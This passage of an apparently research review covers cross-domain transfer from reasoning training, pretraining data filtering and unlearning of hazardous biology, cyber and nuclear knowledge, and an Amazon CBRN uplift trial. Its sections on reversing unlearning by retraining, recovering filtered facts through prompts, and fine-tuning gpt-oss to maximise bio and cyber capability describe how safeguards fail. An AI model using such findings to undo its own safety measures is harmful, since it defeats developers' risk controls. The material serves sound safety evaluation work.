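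Using a test whose format the model already follows can help separate gains in reasoning from gains in formatting. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) does this within mathematics. The base model scored only 13% on one test, largely because it did not follow the answer template, so a big gain there would have been weak evidence of better reasoning. On another test, where the base model already scored 83%, reinforcement learning raised the score to 88%, while fine-tuning alone gave 82%.

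Another check is to compare the trained model with an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same base model, using scores from *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Open-Reasoner-Zero, which starts from Qwen2.5-7B and focuses on mathematics, scored 36.6% on GPQA. That is 7.3 points above the base model (29.3%) but only 2.8 above the instruction-tuned version (33.8%). On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the gain is 11.7 points over the base model and 2.4 over the instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning may itself include practice in reasoning, so the smaller gains could understate what mathematics training adds.

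### Studies that find little transfer

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open-weight models with their versions before reinforcement learning. On average across 16 benchmarks, scores rose 2.9 points in the subjects used for training and fell 3.2 points in others. One coding model lost 23.3 points outside its training area, so a few large losses may account for much of the average decline.

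The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B separately on 40,000 problems in mathematics, in code or in knowledge-intensive subjects such as law and finance, using the same settings for all three runs. Training on mathematics improved performance in code and vice versa, but neither reliably improved performance on medical, legal or financial questions. Training on the knowledge-intensive subjects improved performance in both mathematics and code. The pattern held with another training algorithm, a longer run and a different starting model.

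Transfer can fail even within medicine. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single diagnostic task. The model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, went from 53.5% to 52.5% in English and from 82.8% to 82.9% in Chinese.

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) reports a larger failure in a comparison of two 7-billion-parameter models given the same medical training. One was an ordinary Qwen2.5 base model, and the other had already learned to reason by training on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, mostly in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the ordinary model averaged 60.0% on five medical tests and the reasoning model 31.5%.

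To find out why, the researchers measured how much each step of the models' reasoning reduced uncertainty about the correct answer, and used GPT-4o to check the step's factual claims against medical textbooks. The two models' steps were about equally informative, but the reasoning model's claims agreed with the textbooks less often (54.3% versus 64.2%). This suggests that missing or displaced medical knowledge hurt its performance. Its accuracy also fell from 38.1% to 31.5% during the reinforcement learning stage, so the training may have gone badly.

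Differences in the starting model probably explain much of the disagreement between these studies and the more optimistic ones. Huan and colleagues began with a base model that had not learned to reason at length or to follow answer formats reliably. Hu and colleagues began with one that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, so it had gained most of any general benefit before they first measured it. Gemma's results fit this explanation, since it was already instruction-tuned and gained little.

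The choice of tests also matters, because many GPQA questions require calculation or several steps of deduction, while medical and legal questions depend more on specialist facts or interpreting documents. Even Huan and colleagues found a gain of only 2.6 points on healthcare exams. Model size may contribute to the difference too, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters stores fewer facts to reason with than one with 14 billion.

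### Recall and inference

A question's subject label doesn't show how much reasoning the question requires. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that sorts questions from 11 biomedical benchmarks into those that mainly need recall and those that need several steps of inference. It agreed with experts on 81% of the questions they labelled. Only 32.8% of the questions needed complex reasoning, and both medical and general models scored lower on these than on the recall questions. An average score on a medical benchmark therefore mostly measures recall, and a real improvement in medical reasoning might barely change it.

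Models trained to reason gain more from thinking at length than the 2024 chain-of-thought result would suggest, though the gain still varies with the questions. In *ControlMed* (2025), switching on a medical model's reasoning mode raised its MedQA score from 64.5% to 78.0%, but its MedMCQA score only from 59.2% to 62.2%. The larger gain came on the test that requires more inference. MedQA mostly describes patients and asks for a diagnosis or treatment, while MedMCQA has more short questions about single facts. However, *Med-U1* (2025) reports that extra thinking time, which helps in mathematics and coding, did not consistently help in medicine.

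The 2024 result also needs revising for simple facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) shows that reasoning can help with questions that need no deduction. Writing more text gives the model extra computation before it commits to an answer, whatever the text says, and mentioning related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) adds that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored. A model can sometimes deduce a fact it hasn't stored from others it has, but many facts, such as the result of an unpublished experiment, can't be deduced.

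*Warm Up Before You Train* (2025) includes a small test of whether logic practice helps a model with a factual subject, history. Reinforcement learning on 100 history questions raised a base model's score by 14.8 points, and raised the score of a version that had first practised on logic puzzles by 10.8 points. With only 281 test questions, the difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that logic practice had helped.

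### Mechanisms of transfer

One proposed explanation for why reasoning carries over is that subjects share procedures. Working through cases and ruling out contradictions, for example, could help with puzzles, algorithmic tasks and mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model was trained only on constraint puzzles, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. The share of very hard mathematics problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. *REASONING GYM* (2025) similarly reports that training on algorithmic tasks raised algebra scores by 29.1% and geometry scores by 22.3%.

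Habits of checking work, breaking problems into parts and using tools may carry over too. *MedCalc-R1* (2026) attributes gains on GPQA and school mathematics to rewards that checked the intermediate steps of medical calculations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems that combined physics with mathematics improved performance in chemistry, engineering and law more than training on mathematics alone did. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a model that learned to run code while solving mathematics problems and then also did better in physics and biology.

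Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical account that covers both success and failure. They treat an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution:

P(correct) = sum over valid strategies of P(strategy) × P(correct answer, given the strategy)

Reinforcement learning changes which strategies the model prefers. With one training problem, the preference for a strategy on a new problem changes as follows:

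new weight = old probability × (probability on the training problem after training / before training)^c

The exponent *c* measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two problems are. If *c* is 0, nothing carries over between them. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights turns the weights back into probabilities.

In this invented example, a model can solve problems either by setting up equations or by recalling a similar case, and training does not change how well it carries out either method in a new subject. Training on a mathematics problem raises its use of equations on that problem from 50% to 90%. On a new science problem, its chance of choosing equations before training is 40%. If *c* is 0.5, the weights become 0.4 × √1.8 = 0.54 for equations and 0.6 × √0.2 = 0.27 for recall, so the chance of choosing equations rises to 67%. The effect on accuracy depends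 on the problem.

| What the science problem needs | Chance of success with the right strategy | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equations, and the model knows the facts | 60% | 24% | 40% |
| Equations, but the model lacks the facts | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Recalling a similar case | 60% | 36% | 20% |

The same training produces a large gain in one case, almost no gain in another and a loss in a third. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found some support for this account when they compared Qwen3's answers to 240 questions before and after training. In up to 16 answers per question, the model used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies before training and 2.66 after. About 13% of the answers after training used a strategy that had not appeared in the answers from before training. The model may already have been able to use some of those strategies, because a strategy it uses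 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

The account also helps explain why mathematics training can damage other skills. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training improved puzzle solving but could reduce coding scores, perhaps because coding needs a different kind of reasoning. Yang and colleagues found that the order of training matters. Their model scored 38.3% on GPQA after science training, but only 25.4% after they then trained it on mathematics. It scored 40.8% when they trained it on mathematics first and science second.

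Training can also make a model too dependent on one style of answer. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on mathematical solutions. Its score on one science test fell from 42.2% to 0%, but its score on GPQA, another science test, rose from 42.4% to 56.1%, so it can't have lost all its scientific knowledge. The model probably ran out of space while still reasoning on the first test, which allowed answers of up to 4,096 tokens, compared with 32,768 on GPQA.

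Even the details of the reward affect transfer. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) compares four ways of rewarding a model for mathematics alone. Average GPQA scores ranged from 28.3% to 30.9%, and MMLU-Pro scores from 47.1% to 50.6%. These differences are about as large as Open-Reasoner-Zero's gain over an instruction-tuned model.

### What carries over to hazardous subjects

These experiments are only indirect evidence about weapons and cyberattacks, because the Huan, Hu and two Cheng teams tested their models on ordinary benchmarks and not on WMDP, virology troubleshooting or hacking challenges.

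The results make transfer most plausible for cyber capability. Training on either mathematics or code usually improves performance on the other, and a model that learns to use tools in one subject can do so in others. But hacking also requires knowledge of particular systems and their weaknesses, which training on mathematics doesn't provide.

In biology and chemistry, better reasoning should help more with troubleshooting than with fact questions. A model that already knows how a laboratory procedure works could become better at finding the step that went wrong, even if its developer added no biology to the training data. It could also recall facts that it had previously failed to produce, so a low score on a knowledge test before reasoning training doesn't guarantee a low score afterwards. These experiments don't show whether tacit skills improve, because they all score written answers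 or code.

General training in physics and mathematics could improve a model's calculations about radiological and nuclear weapons where these rely on published science. Access and classified knowledge would remain obstacles, so the model might do better on the academic part of a nuclear evaluation without becoming much more useful to someone trying to build a weapon.

Mathematics training may also change which requests a model refuses. In experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Qwen3's refusal accuracy on the safety benchmark WildGuardTest fell from 74.0% to 66.3%, while Gemma's fell only from 77.1% to 75.9%. If Qwen3's drop means it became less likely to refuse harmful requests, its score on a test with hazardous questions could rise without any gain in ability.

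All the controlled experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. The largest current models store more specialist facts, so better reasoning could improve their performance in hazardous subjects more than it did in these tests. But developers have already trained them extensively to reason, so further mathematics training may add less. Either way, the effect should be smaller for a model whose developer has kept the relevant facts out of its training data.

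## Experiments that remove or add knowledge of one threat

Developers can change what a model knows about one threat while leaving most of its training unchanged. They can filter documents about the threat out of the pretraining data, the large body of text from which the model first learns. They can also remove the knowledge after pretraining, which is called unlearning, or add knowledge by training the model further in one hazardous domain. If a model loses its knowledge of biological threats but stays as good at everything else, general capability alone can't determine hazardous knowledge, and a model could be weak in biology and strong in cyber.

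### Filtering biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models had the same design and each saw 550 billion tokens of text, but the team first removed documents related to dangerous biology from the training data for some of them.

To find those documents, the team started from the scientific papers that WMDP's makers had collected as examples of hazardous biology. A language model picked out technical terms from these papers to form a blocklist of 6,178. The "strong" filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a final stage with more scientific text. On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but roughly half of the documents it caught were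 harmless. Some of its terms, such as "bioinformatics", are common in ordinary biology.

The "weak" filter worked the same way in the main stage. In the final stage, a second program reviewed the documents that the blocklist had caught and restored some, so only 5% were lost. The team had trained this program on hazardous text and on harmless text that included papers on cybersecurity, chemistry and physics, so it should have learned to keep documents on those subjects.

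O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP's biology questions, after making them harder to answer through shortcuts. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three language models all answered 405 of the questions, almost a third, correctly from the answer options alone. The team removed those 405. In a second version of the test, they hid the options and checked which of the four answers the model rated most likely. If WMDP's chemistry and cyber questions contain similar shortcuts, part of the correlation between scores on its three sections comes from skill at exploiting them.

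The table includes a result from Anthropic's filtering study, described below. The table's last column shows how much of the score above chance (25%) disappeared.

| Filter and test | Without filter | With filter | Above-chance score removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong filter, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 42% |
| Strong filter, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | All |
| Weak filter, options shown | 43.0% | 34.0% | 50% |
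| Weak filter, options hidden | 36.3% | 26.8% | 84% |
| Anthropic's filter, options shown | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |

With the options hidden, the model with the strong filter did no better than guessing. Its higher score with the options visible could reflect some remaining knowledge or shortcuts that O'Brien and colleagues didn't catch. They also gave the unfiltered model and the one with the weak filter extra practice on multiple-choice questions. Both gained about 2 points and the gap between them stayed at about 10, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the losses.

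Filtering hardly changed general ability. The MMLU score was 44.9% without a filter, 43.2% with the strong filter and 44.8% with the weak one. The average over MMLU and three tests of reading and everyday reasoning was 56.1% without a filter, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one. Most of the increase with the weak filter came from a single reading test. An evaluator who knew only these general scores would have predicted about the same amount of hazardous knowledge in all three models.

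The researchers' claim of no apparent net loss covers abilities outside biology. They treated high-school and college biology as knowledge worth keeping and tested it separately, but left virology out of that test because it overlaps too much with WMDP. How separable dangerous biology looks from ordinary biology therefore depends partly on where researchers draw the line between the two.

The team also tested whether supplying the missing information in the prompt would close the gap. They produced 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without its abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. The filter had removed facts from memory, but the filtered models could still read a technical passage and use it.

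A filtered model with a search tool could therefore recover a lot of published information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same tool directly, so the model might add little. But the person would still need to understand the results, and a strong model could help with that.

### What filtering costs in nearby subjects

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to remove harmful information about all four CBRN classes at once. They trained a classifier, a small language model, on labelled examples to score each document for harmfulness, and dropped every document that scored above a chosen threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents for each.

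At the threshold Chen and colleagues selected, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). They describe this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, and the 2.9-point drop is a third of that. The drop is probably real, but the experiment is a weak test of how much filtering can remove, because the unfiltered model, which they describe only as medium-sized, had little knowledge of hazardous subjects.

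Scores on ordinary chemistry and biology, general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. More aggressive filtering mainly lowered scores on ordinary chemistry and biology, as one would expect if hazardous CBRN knowledge overlaps with those sciences much more than with prose or code.

Recognising a harmful document also turned out to differ from predicting what a model will learn from it. One classifier was the best at separating harmful from harmless examples written by a language model. But when the researchers added it as a second step in the real filter, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than the model trained without a filter.

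Chen and colleagues filtered all four classes together and reported one combined score, so their results can't show whether filtering out only biology would also reduce knowledge of chemistry. WMDP also has no radiological or nuclear section, so a loss of knowledge in those domains would barely have affected the score.

Filtering can also work on individual words. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The models were too small to test for dangerous capabilities, so the researchers removed medical knowledge instead and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their classifier marked medical tokens within each document, using the words on both sides to tell, for example, whether "virus" meant an infection or malicious software. During training, the model either learned nothing from the marked tokens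 or didn't see them at all.

The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Their biology scores fell slightly, while their scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects didn't change. Rathi and Radford calculated that an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 as much computation to predict medical text as well as their 1.8-billion-parameter model with the strictest token filter. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both filters worked better on larger models. *DETER* (2026) notes in its review of their results that starting the filter later in training weakens it.

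A similar pattern appears in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The developers of one such model, ESM3-open, left many viral proteins out of its training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), this made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss for other proteins.

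In all these experiments, performance fell most in the filtered subject, slightly or undetectably in related subjects, and hardly at all elsewhere. Filtering may suit this kind of knowledge especially well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness almost anywhere.

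### Removing one threat and keeping another

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) comes closest to testing whether filtering out training data on one threat affects capability in another. It treats virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a relatively rare programming language, as four separate domains. Its main models had 800 million parameters and were trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each domain they were meant to learn.

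The team compared two methods. In ordinary filtering, they trained five models, one on the general data alone and four on the general data plus one domain each. The other method, GRAM, needs only one model, with a small removable module for each domain. Text from a domain always updates that domain's module but updates the shared part of the model only some of the time. Deleting a module then removes much of what the model learned about that domain.

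They scored each model by how well it predicted text from each domain, and expressed the result as a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training the baseline needed to predict the text equally well / the baseline's full training

The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data. A ratio of 1 means the tested model predicts the text as well as the fully trained baseline, and 0.5 means it does as well as the baseline did halfway through training.

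The filtered models averaged 0.99 on general text. Both methods kept performance near the baseline in the chosen domain and well below it in the excluded domains. With GRAM, the virology ratio stayed high whether the other three modules were on or off, so predicting virology text didn't depend on the cyber and nuclear modules. The shared part of the model had learned from all four domains, though, so the domains weren't completely independent.

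Roland and colleagues also trained filtered models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters on general data and virology, leaving out the other three domains. Performance on virology stayed close to the baseline at every size, while performance on the excluded domains fell further behind as the models grew. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which carry over to any subject, while larger models learn more subject-specific content, which they can't get from general text alone.

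There were also signs of transfer between domains. The researchers think that training on all four domains improved GRAM's performance in the ones it kept, compared with filtered models that saw only one. A smaller experiment with children's stories on different topics shows the trade-off more clearly. Letting text on a special topic update the shared part of the model improved learning but made it harder to remove one topic cleanly. When such text never updated the shared part, the compute ratio was 0.88 for topics the model kept and 0.69 for topics the researchers removed. When it always did, the ratios were 1.04 and 0.89.

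Incomplete filtering leaves much more knowledge in the model. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, the team labelled only half of the training data by domain and let the filter treat the rest as general text. The compute ratio in the domains the filter was meant to remove was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Readers can therefore infer little about what a model knows from a developer's statement that it filtered a subject, unless the developer also reports how much of that material it caught.

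These results suggest that models learn much of virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics separately. But the scores measure how well the models predict text, not whether they can troubleshoot an experiment or break into a network. The nuclear material was research papers with no direct connection to weapons design, and chemistry wasn't one of the four domains. Some web pages about viruses and computer security probably also remained in the general data. Anthropic's summary of the work, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

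### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it takes much less compute than training a new one. "The WMDP Benchmark: Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning" (2024) introduced both the benchmark and an unlearning method called RMU. RMU trains the model further so that hazardous text produces random internal activity, while harmless text produces the same activity as before. The paper reports unlearning experiments on biology and cybersecurity, and on ordinary subjects such as physics, chemistry and law.

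Unlearning was easier to reverse than filtering in Rathi and Radford's experiments on medical knowledge. RMU, an unlearning method, initially made the model much worse at predicting medical text than filtering did, but the model recovered faster when they trained it on medical text again. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed about a thirteenth as much further training as the model with the strictest token filter to match an unfiltered model. RMU's resistance to further training also weakened faster than filtering's as models grew.

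Roland and colleagues tested a different unlearning method, MaxEnt, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. In the children's stories experiment, MaxEnt lowered the compute ratio on removed topics to 0.84, but brief retraining raised it back to 0.98. With filtering, the same retraining raised the ratio only from 0.78 to 0.87. Further training also reversed most of MaxEnt's effect on the four realistic domains.

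Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on text unrelated to biology restored much of the hazardous knowledge in models treated this way. Because that training supplied no new biology, the facts must still have been in the model. The same training didn't change the filtered models' scores.

A model can therefore score low after unlearning and still have the capability, just as it can when it refuses to answer. This makes unlearning weaker evidence than filtering that two domains are separable, because it may show only that researchers can suppress the capability in one of them.

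The side effects of removing knowledge vary by method. Chen and colleagues warn that unlearning can impair useful abilities, but O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, like filtering, had only a minor effect on general scores. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking also made the model worse at answering hazardous questions when the answer was in the prompt, so it interferes with how a model uses biological information as well as with what it can recall.

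### Adding training in one domain

Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in 2025, OpenAI tried to increase dangerous capabilities rather than remove them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it for biology on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and for cybersecurity on hacking challenges.

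Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was below the High level in both domains. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have raised biological capability slightly. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss-120b hadn't reached High in either domain (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

The biology and cyber results have different baselines. OpenAI had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to the model card as quoted by Fortune (2025). The extra biology training therefore had to make up for missing facts, though the web browser may have supplied some of them.

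The comparison with o3 shows how far determined training could take gpt-oss in each domain, but not whether training in one improves the other. To test that, researchers would have to give the biology-trained version the cyber tests and the cyber-trained version the biology tests. They would also need a third version with the same amount of ordinary training, because practice with long, tool-based tasks on any subject could raise scores in both domains.

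A gain on a knowledge test wouldn't prove that a model had learned hazardous facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on documents that deliberately contained false information about biological threats, expecting this to lower their scores. Instead, the training often raised scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that exposure to biological language made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the test.

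### Separable facts and shared reasoning

The case for separability is strongest for facts. A developer can remove much of a model's knowledge of one subject with little effect on its general scores, so good general scores don't guarantee hazardous knowledge. But a strong reasoner may be able to work out some of the facts that a filter removed. A simple formula shows how this changes the effect of filtering:

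P(correct) = k + (1 − k) × r

*k* is the share of the necessary facts that the model has stored, and *r* is the chance that it can work out a fact it hasn't stored. In the invented example below, a filter lowers *k* from 70% to 10%. The last column shows the chance of getting five facts right in a row, which a task with several steps might require.

| Model | *k* | *r* | One fact | Five facts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
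| Weak reasoner, unfiltered | 70% | 5% | 72% | 19% |
| Weak reasoner, filtered | 10% | 5% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| Strong reasoner, unfiltered | 70% | 50% | 85% | 44% |
| Strong reasoner, filtered | 10% | 50% | 55% | 5% |

The same filter lowers the weak reasoner's chance of getting a single fact right by 57 percentage points, and the strong reasoner's by only 30. But the strong reasoner still loses nearly nine-tenths of its chance of completing the five-step task. It could therefore do fairly well on a question set and still be much less useful in practice than an unfiltered model. The formula treats each fact as independent, and a model that can check its work and try again would do better than the figures in the last column.

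The value of *r* probably also differs between domains, because more results follow from general principles in physics than in virology. If so, equally thorough filters would leave a model with more capability for the calculations in a nuclear project than for the laboratory work in a biological one.

None of these experiments directly tests whether a strong reasoner can rebuild knowledge that a filter removed. The largest models of known size in the comparisons of filtered and unfiltered models are those of O'Brien and colleagues, which have 6.9 billion parameters and had no separate training in following instructions. Roland and colleagues say they don't know how later stages of training would affect the separation they achieved. They found that the gap widens with model size, which is some evidence against rebuilding, at least up to 5 billion parameters, but their models predicted text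 without working through problems at length.

Other observations suggest that models may be able to rebuild knowledge that was filtered out. Filtered models can still use biological information when someone supplies it, so they can still reason about the subject. Models can also learn from very little text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. A more capable model might recover more from the fragments that a filter misses. In a post on the online forum LessWrong, O'Brien argues that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve. This is a forecast rather than an experimental result, but O'Brien led one of the main filtering studies.

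Filtering out hazardous biological knowledge leaves a model's coding and general reasoning nearly intact. A low biology score in a filtered model is therefore poor evidence of low cyber capability, and a high cyber score is poor evidence that the model has the filtered knowledge. To predict one capability from the other, evaluators would have to know what the developer filtered and how well the filter worked, but O'Brien and colleagues found that the companies that mentioned filtering hadn't published precise details of either.

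## Controlled studies of people using models

Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people by comparing those who have one with those who have only ordinary internet resources. Testing a model alone can't show what a person would achieve with its help, because a beginner may ask the wrong question or trust a wrong answer.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that covered all four CBRN classes with one model and one scoring method. Nine of the ten earlier studies it reviews dealt only or mainly with biology. The trial left out cyberattacks, so it can't show whether a model's cyber capability predicts its capability in the other domains, or the reverse.

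### Amazon's trial in four domains

The researchers, mostly from Amazon, tested a pre-release model with 527 participants who had little relevant expertise, though the group sizes they report add up to 531. Each participant wrote a plan for a fictional attacker whose goal, weapon material and budget the researchers had chosen.

| Group | Day 1 (six hours) | Day 2 (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Writes a plan with the internet only | Revises the same plan with the model |
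| B | Writes a plan with the internet only | Does not return |
| C | Writes a plan with the model | Does not return |

Generative uplift is the benefit of having the model while writing a plan from scratch. The researchers measured it by comparing Group C's scores with the first-day scores of Groups A and B combined. Revisionist uplift is the benefit of having the model while improving an existing plan. They measured it by comparing Group A's second-day scores with its first-day scores.

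At least two technical experts and two experts in terrorism or security operations scored each plan, without knowing whether its writer had used the model. The technical experts rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage on 11-point scales and estimated its chance of success. The operational experts assessed whether the attacker would avoid arrest and manage the non-scientific parts. Both panels also judged the plan as a whole. When two experts disagreed widely, another expert joined them, and the researchers averaged the scores.

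The paper's breakdown lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, 78 in total, but its conclusion gives 67. Double counting probably explains the difference of 11, because the breakdown lists 11 technical experts for radiological plans and 11 for nuclear plans, and Gupta and colleagues note that these were largely the same people.

Uplift counts as material if the gain on at least one measure meets two conditions in both the generative and the revisionist comparison. The gain must be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. It must also be at least 10% of the measure's range, such as 10 percentage points on an estimated chance of success. A gain of 15 points in writing from scratch and 6 in revising would not qualify.

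The experts also rated how close the model's help with each assisted plan came to teaching by someone with a relevant doctorate. The table shows the share of plans for which they rated the help expert-level or better. The fourth column shows their average estimate of the chance that the attacker would deliver the weapon or, in the nuclear scenario, the material. Where the technical and operational panels' averages differed, the column shows the lower one.

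| Domain | Plans written or revised with the model | Expert-level or better | Chance of delivery | Material uplift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | 8% | No |

### Expert-level help without uplift

The expert ratings would not have predicted where uplift appeared. They were almost identical for chemical and radiological plans, but only the radiological domain showed material uplift. A 50% cutoff would have flagged both domains, and the 10% cutoff that Gupta and colleagues chose flagged all four.

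The mismatch is less surprising because an expert rating describes a plan someone wrote with the model, whereas uplift is the improvement over plans people wrote without it. If people with only the internet also write good chemical plans, the model can give expert-level help and still add little uplift.

The 69% for chemistry and 19% for biology came from different technical experts, so part of that gap could also reflect stricter standards among the biologists. This explanation works less well for the gap between radiological and nuclear plans, because mostly the same people rated both.

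Another measure, whether the model gave technical instructions, hardly varied between domains. In every domain, at least 96% of the model-assisted plans involved a conversation that counted as instruction. The test was lenient, since a conversation counted if it contained an instructional word such as "steps" and a technical word such as "gram".

Gupta and colleagues also asked whether the plans were reliable enough to succeed. They used records of past plots to set a different threshold in each domain for the estimated chance of delivery. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, the threshold was the share of plots in which attackers had used an agent, which was about 55% of 387 chemical plots, 26% of 89 biological plots and 7% of 42 radiological plots. For nuclear material, the threshold was 17%, because nobody recovered the material in 4 of 23 known thefts.

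The radiological threshold was only 7%, and it was based on just three cases in which attackers used radiological material. Radiological plans passed it with an estimated chance of 23%, which would have been too low to pass in chemistry or biology. Chemical plans, at 11%, failed their own threshold but would have passed the radiological one. The domains did receive different scores, but which of them passed depended heavily on how the researchers set the thresholds.

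### Does each domain need its own evaluation?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that evaluators must assess each domain separately, because capabilities vary between domains in ways that general benchmarks can't predict. The model they tested crossed the threshold for material uplift in the radiological domain but not in the other three. In the threshold sense of prediction, then, a positive radiological result doesn't guarantee a positive result elsewhere.

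The trial can't show whether a model that gives material uplift in biology would also give it in the radiological domain, because uplift crossed the threshold only there. A positive result in a harder domain could still predict a positive radiological result if the radiological threshold is the easiest to reach. The same general ability can produce very different results when one threat has a harder stage, as in the simple model of a multi-stage attack.

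A trial of one model measures its level in each domain, but researchers would need to test several models to learn whether one level predicts another, either because models rank in the same order across domains or because gains in different domains occur together. The trial also doesn't support the claim about general benchmarks, because it didn't compare uplift with any benchmark scores.

One pass and three fails could even occur if the model helped equally in every domain. Suppose the true gain on a single measure were exactly 10% of the range in all four domains. In each comparison, chance would put the measured gain above 10% about half the time, so a domain would pass both comparisons about a quarter of the time if they were independent. The probability that exactly one domain passed would be

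4 × 0.25 × 0.75³ = 0.42

This illustration is rough, because the real rule uses many measures and also requires statistical significance, and because the two comparisons share Group A's first-day scores. But it shows why evidence that the domains differ should come from directly comparing the sizes of the gains. Gupta and colleagues don't describe a statistical test that does this.

The scenarios differed too. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios each gave a lone attacker $7,500, while the nuclear scenario gave a black-market smuggler $75,000. The smuggler only had to acquire nuclear material and take it across a border, so the nuclear result is little evidence of how much a model helps with designing or building a weapon. The attacker's goal was at least 100 casualties in the chemical scenario, 100 serious infections in the biological one, and 100 people exposed to dangerous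 radiation in the radiological one. The radiological goal may be easier to achieve than the other two.

The participants' backgrounds also differed between domains. Those in the chemical, biological and radiological groups had completed at least one relevant college course, while the nuclear group had no such requirement. Each domain had only one scenario, so the trial can't separate the effect of the domain from that of the particular attack the researchers chose.

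Some of the measured revisionist uplift could have come from additional time rather than from the model. Group A had four extra hours and a second look at its plans, and no group revised without the model. A fourth group that returned on the second day with only the internet would have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra time.

The radiological result is also puzzling. The decision rule requires gains in both comparisons. The results table marks the radiological domain as meeting this rule, but the text describes only generative uplift. Technical experts put the chance of delivery at 28% for plans that people wrote with the model from the start and 17% for plans they revised with it. Elsewhere, Gupta and colleagues summarise the radiological result as "slightly above" the threshold.

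As in Meta's tests of Llama 3, the experts scored written plans that nobody carried out, so a plausible plan with an error they missed would score too high. They also scored each stage as if the previous ones had succeeded, which helps isolate the stages but hides how an early mistake could ruin the later ones.

After the trial, Amazon added training data aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content filters. When the researchers retested the model, it no longer exceeded the thresholds. The retest measured the model together with its safeguards, so the model may still have the underlying capability.

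### Trials in biology alone

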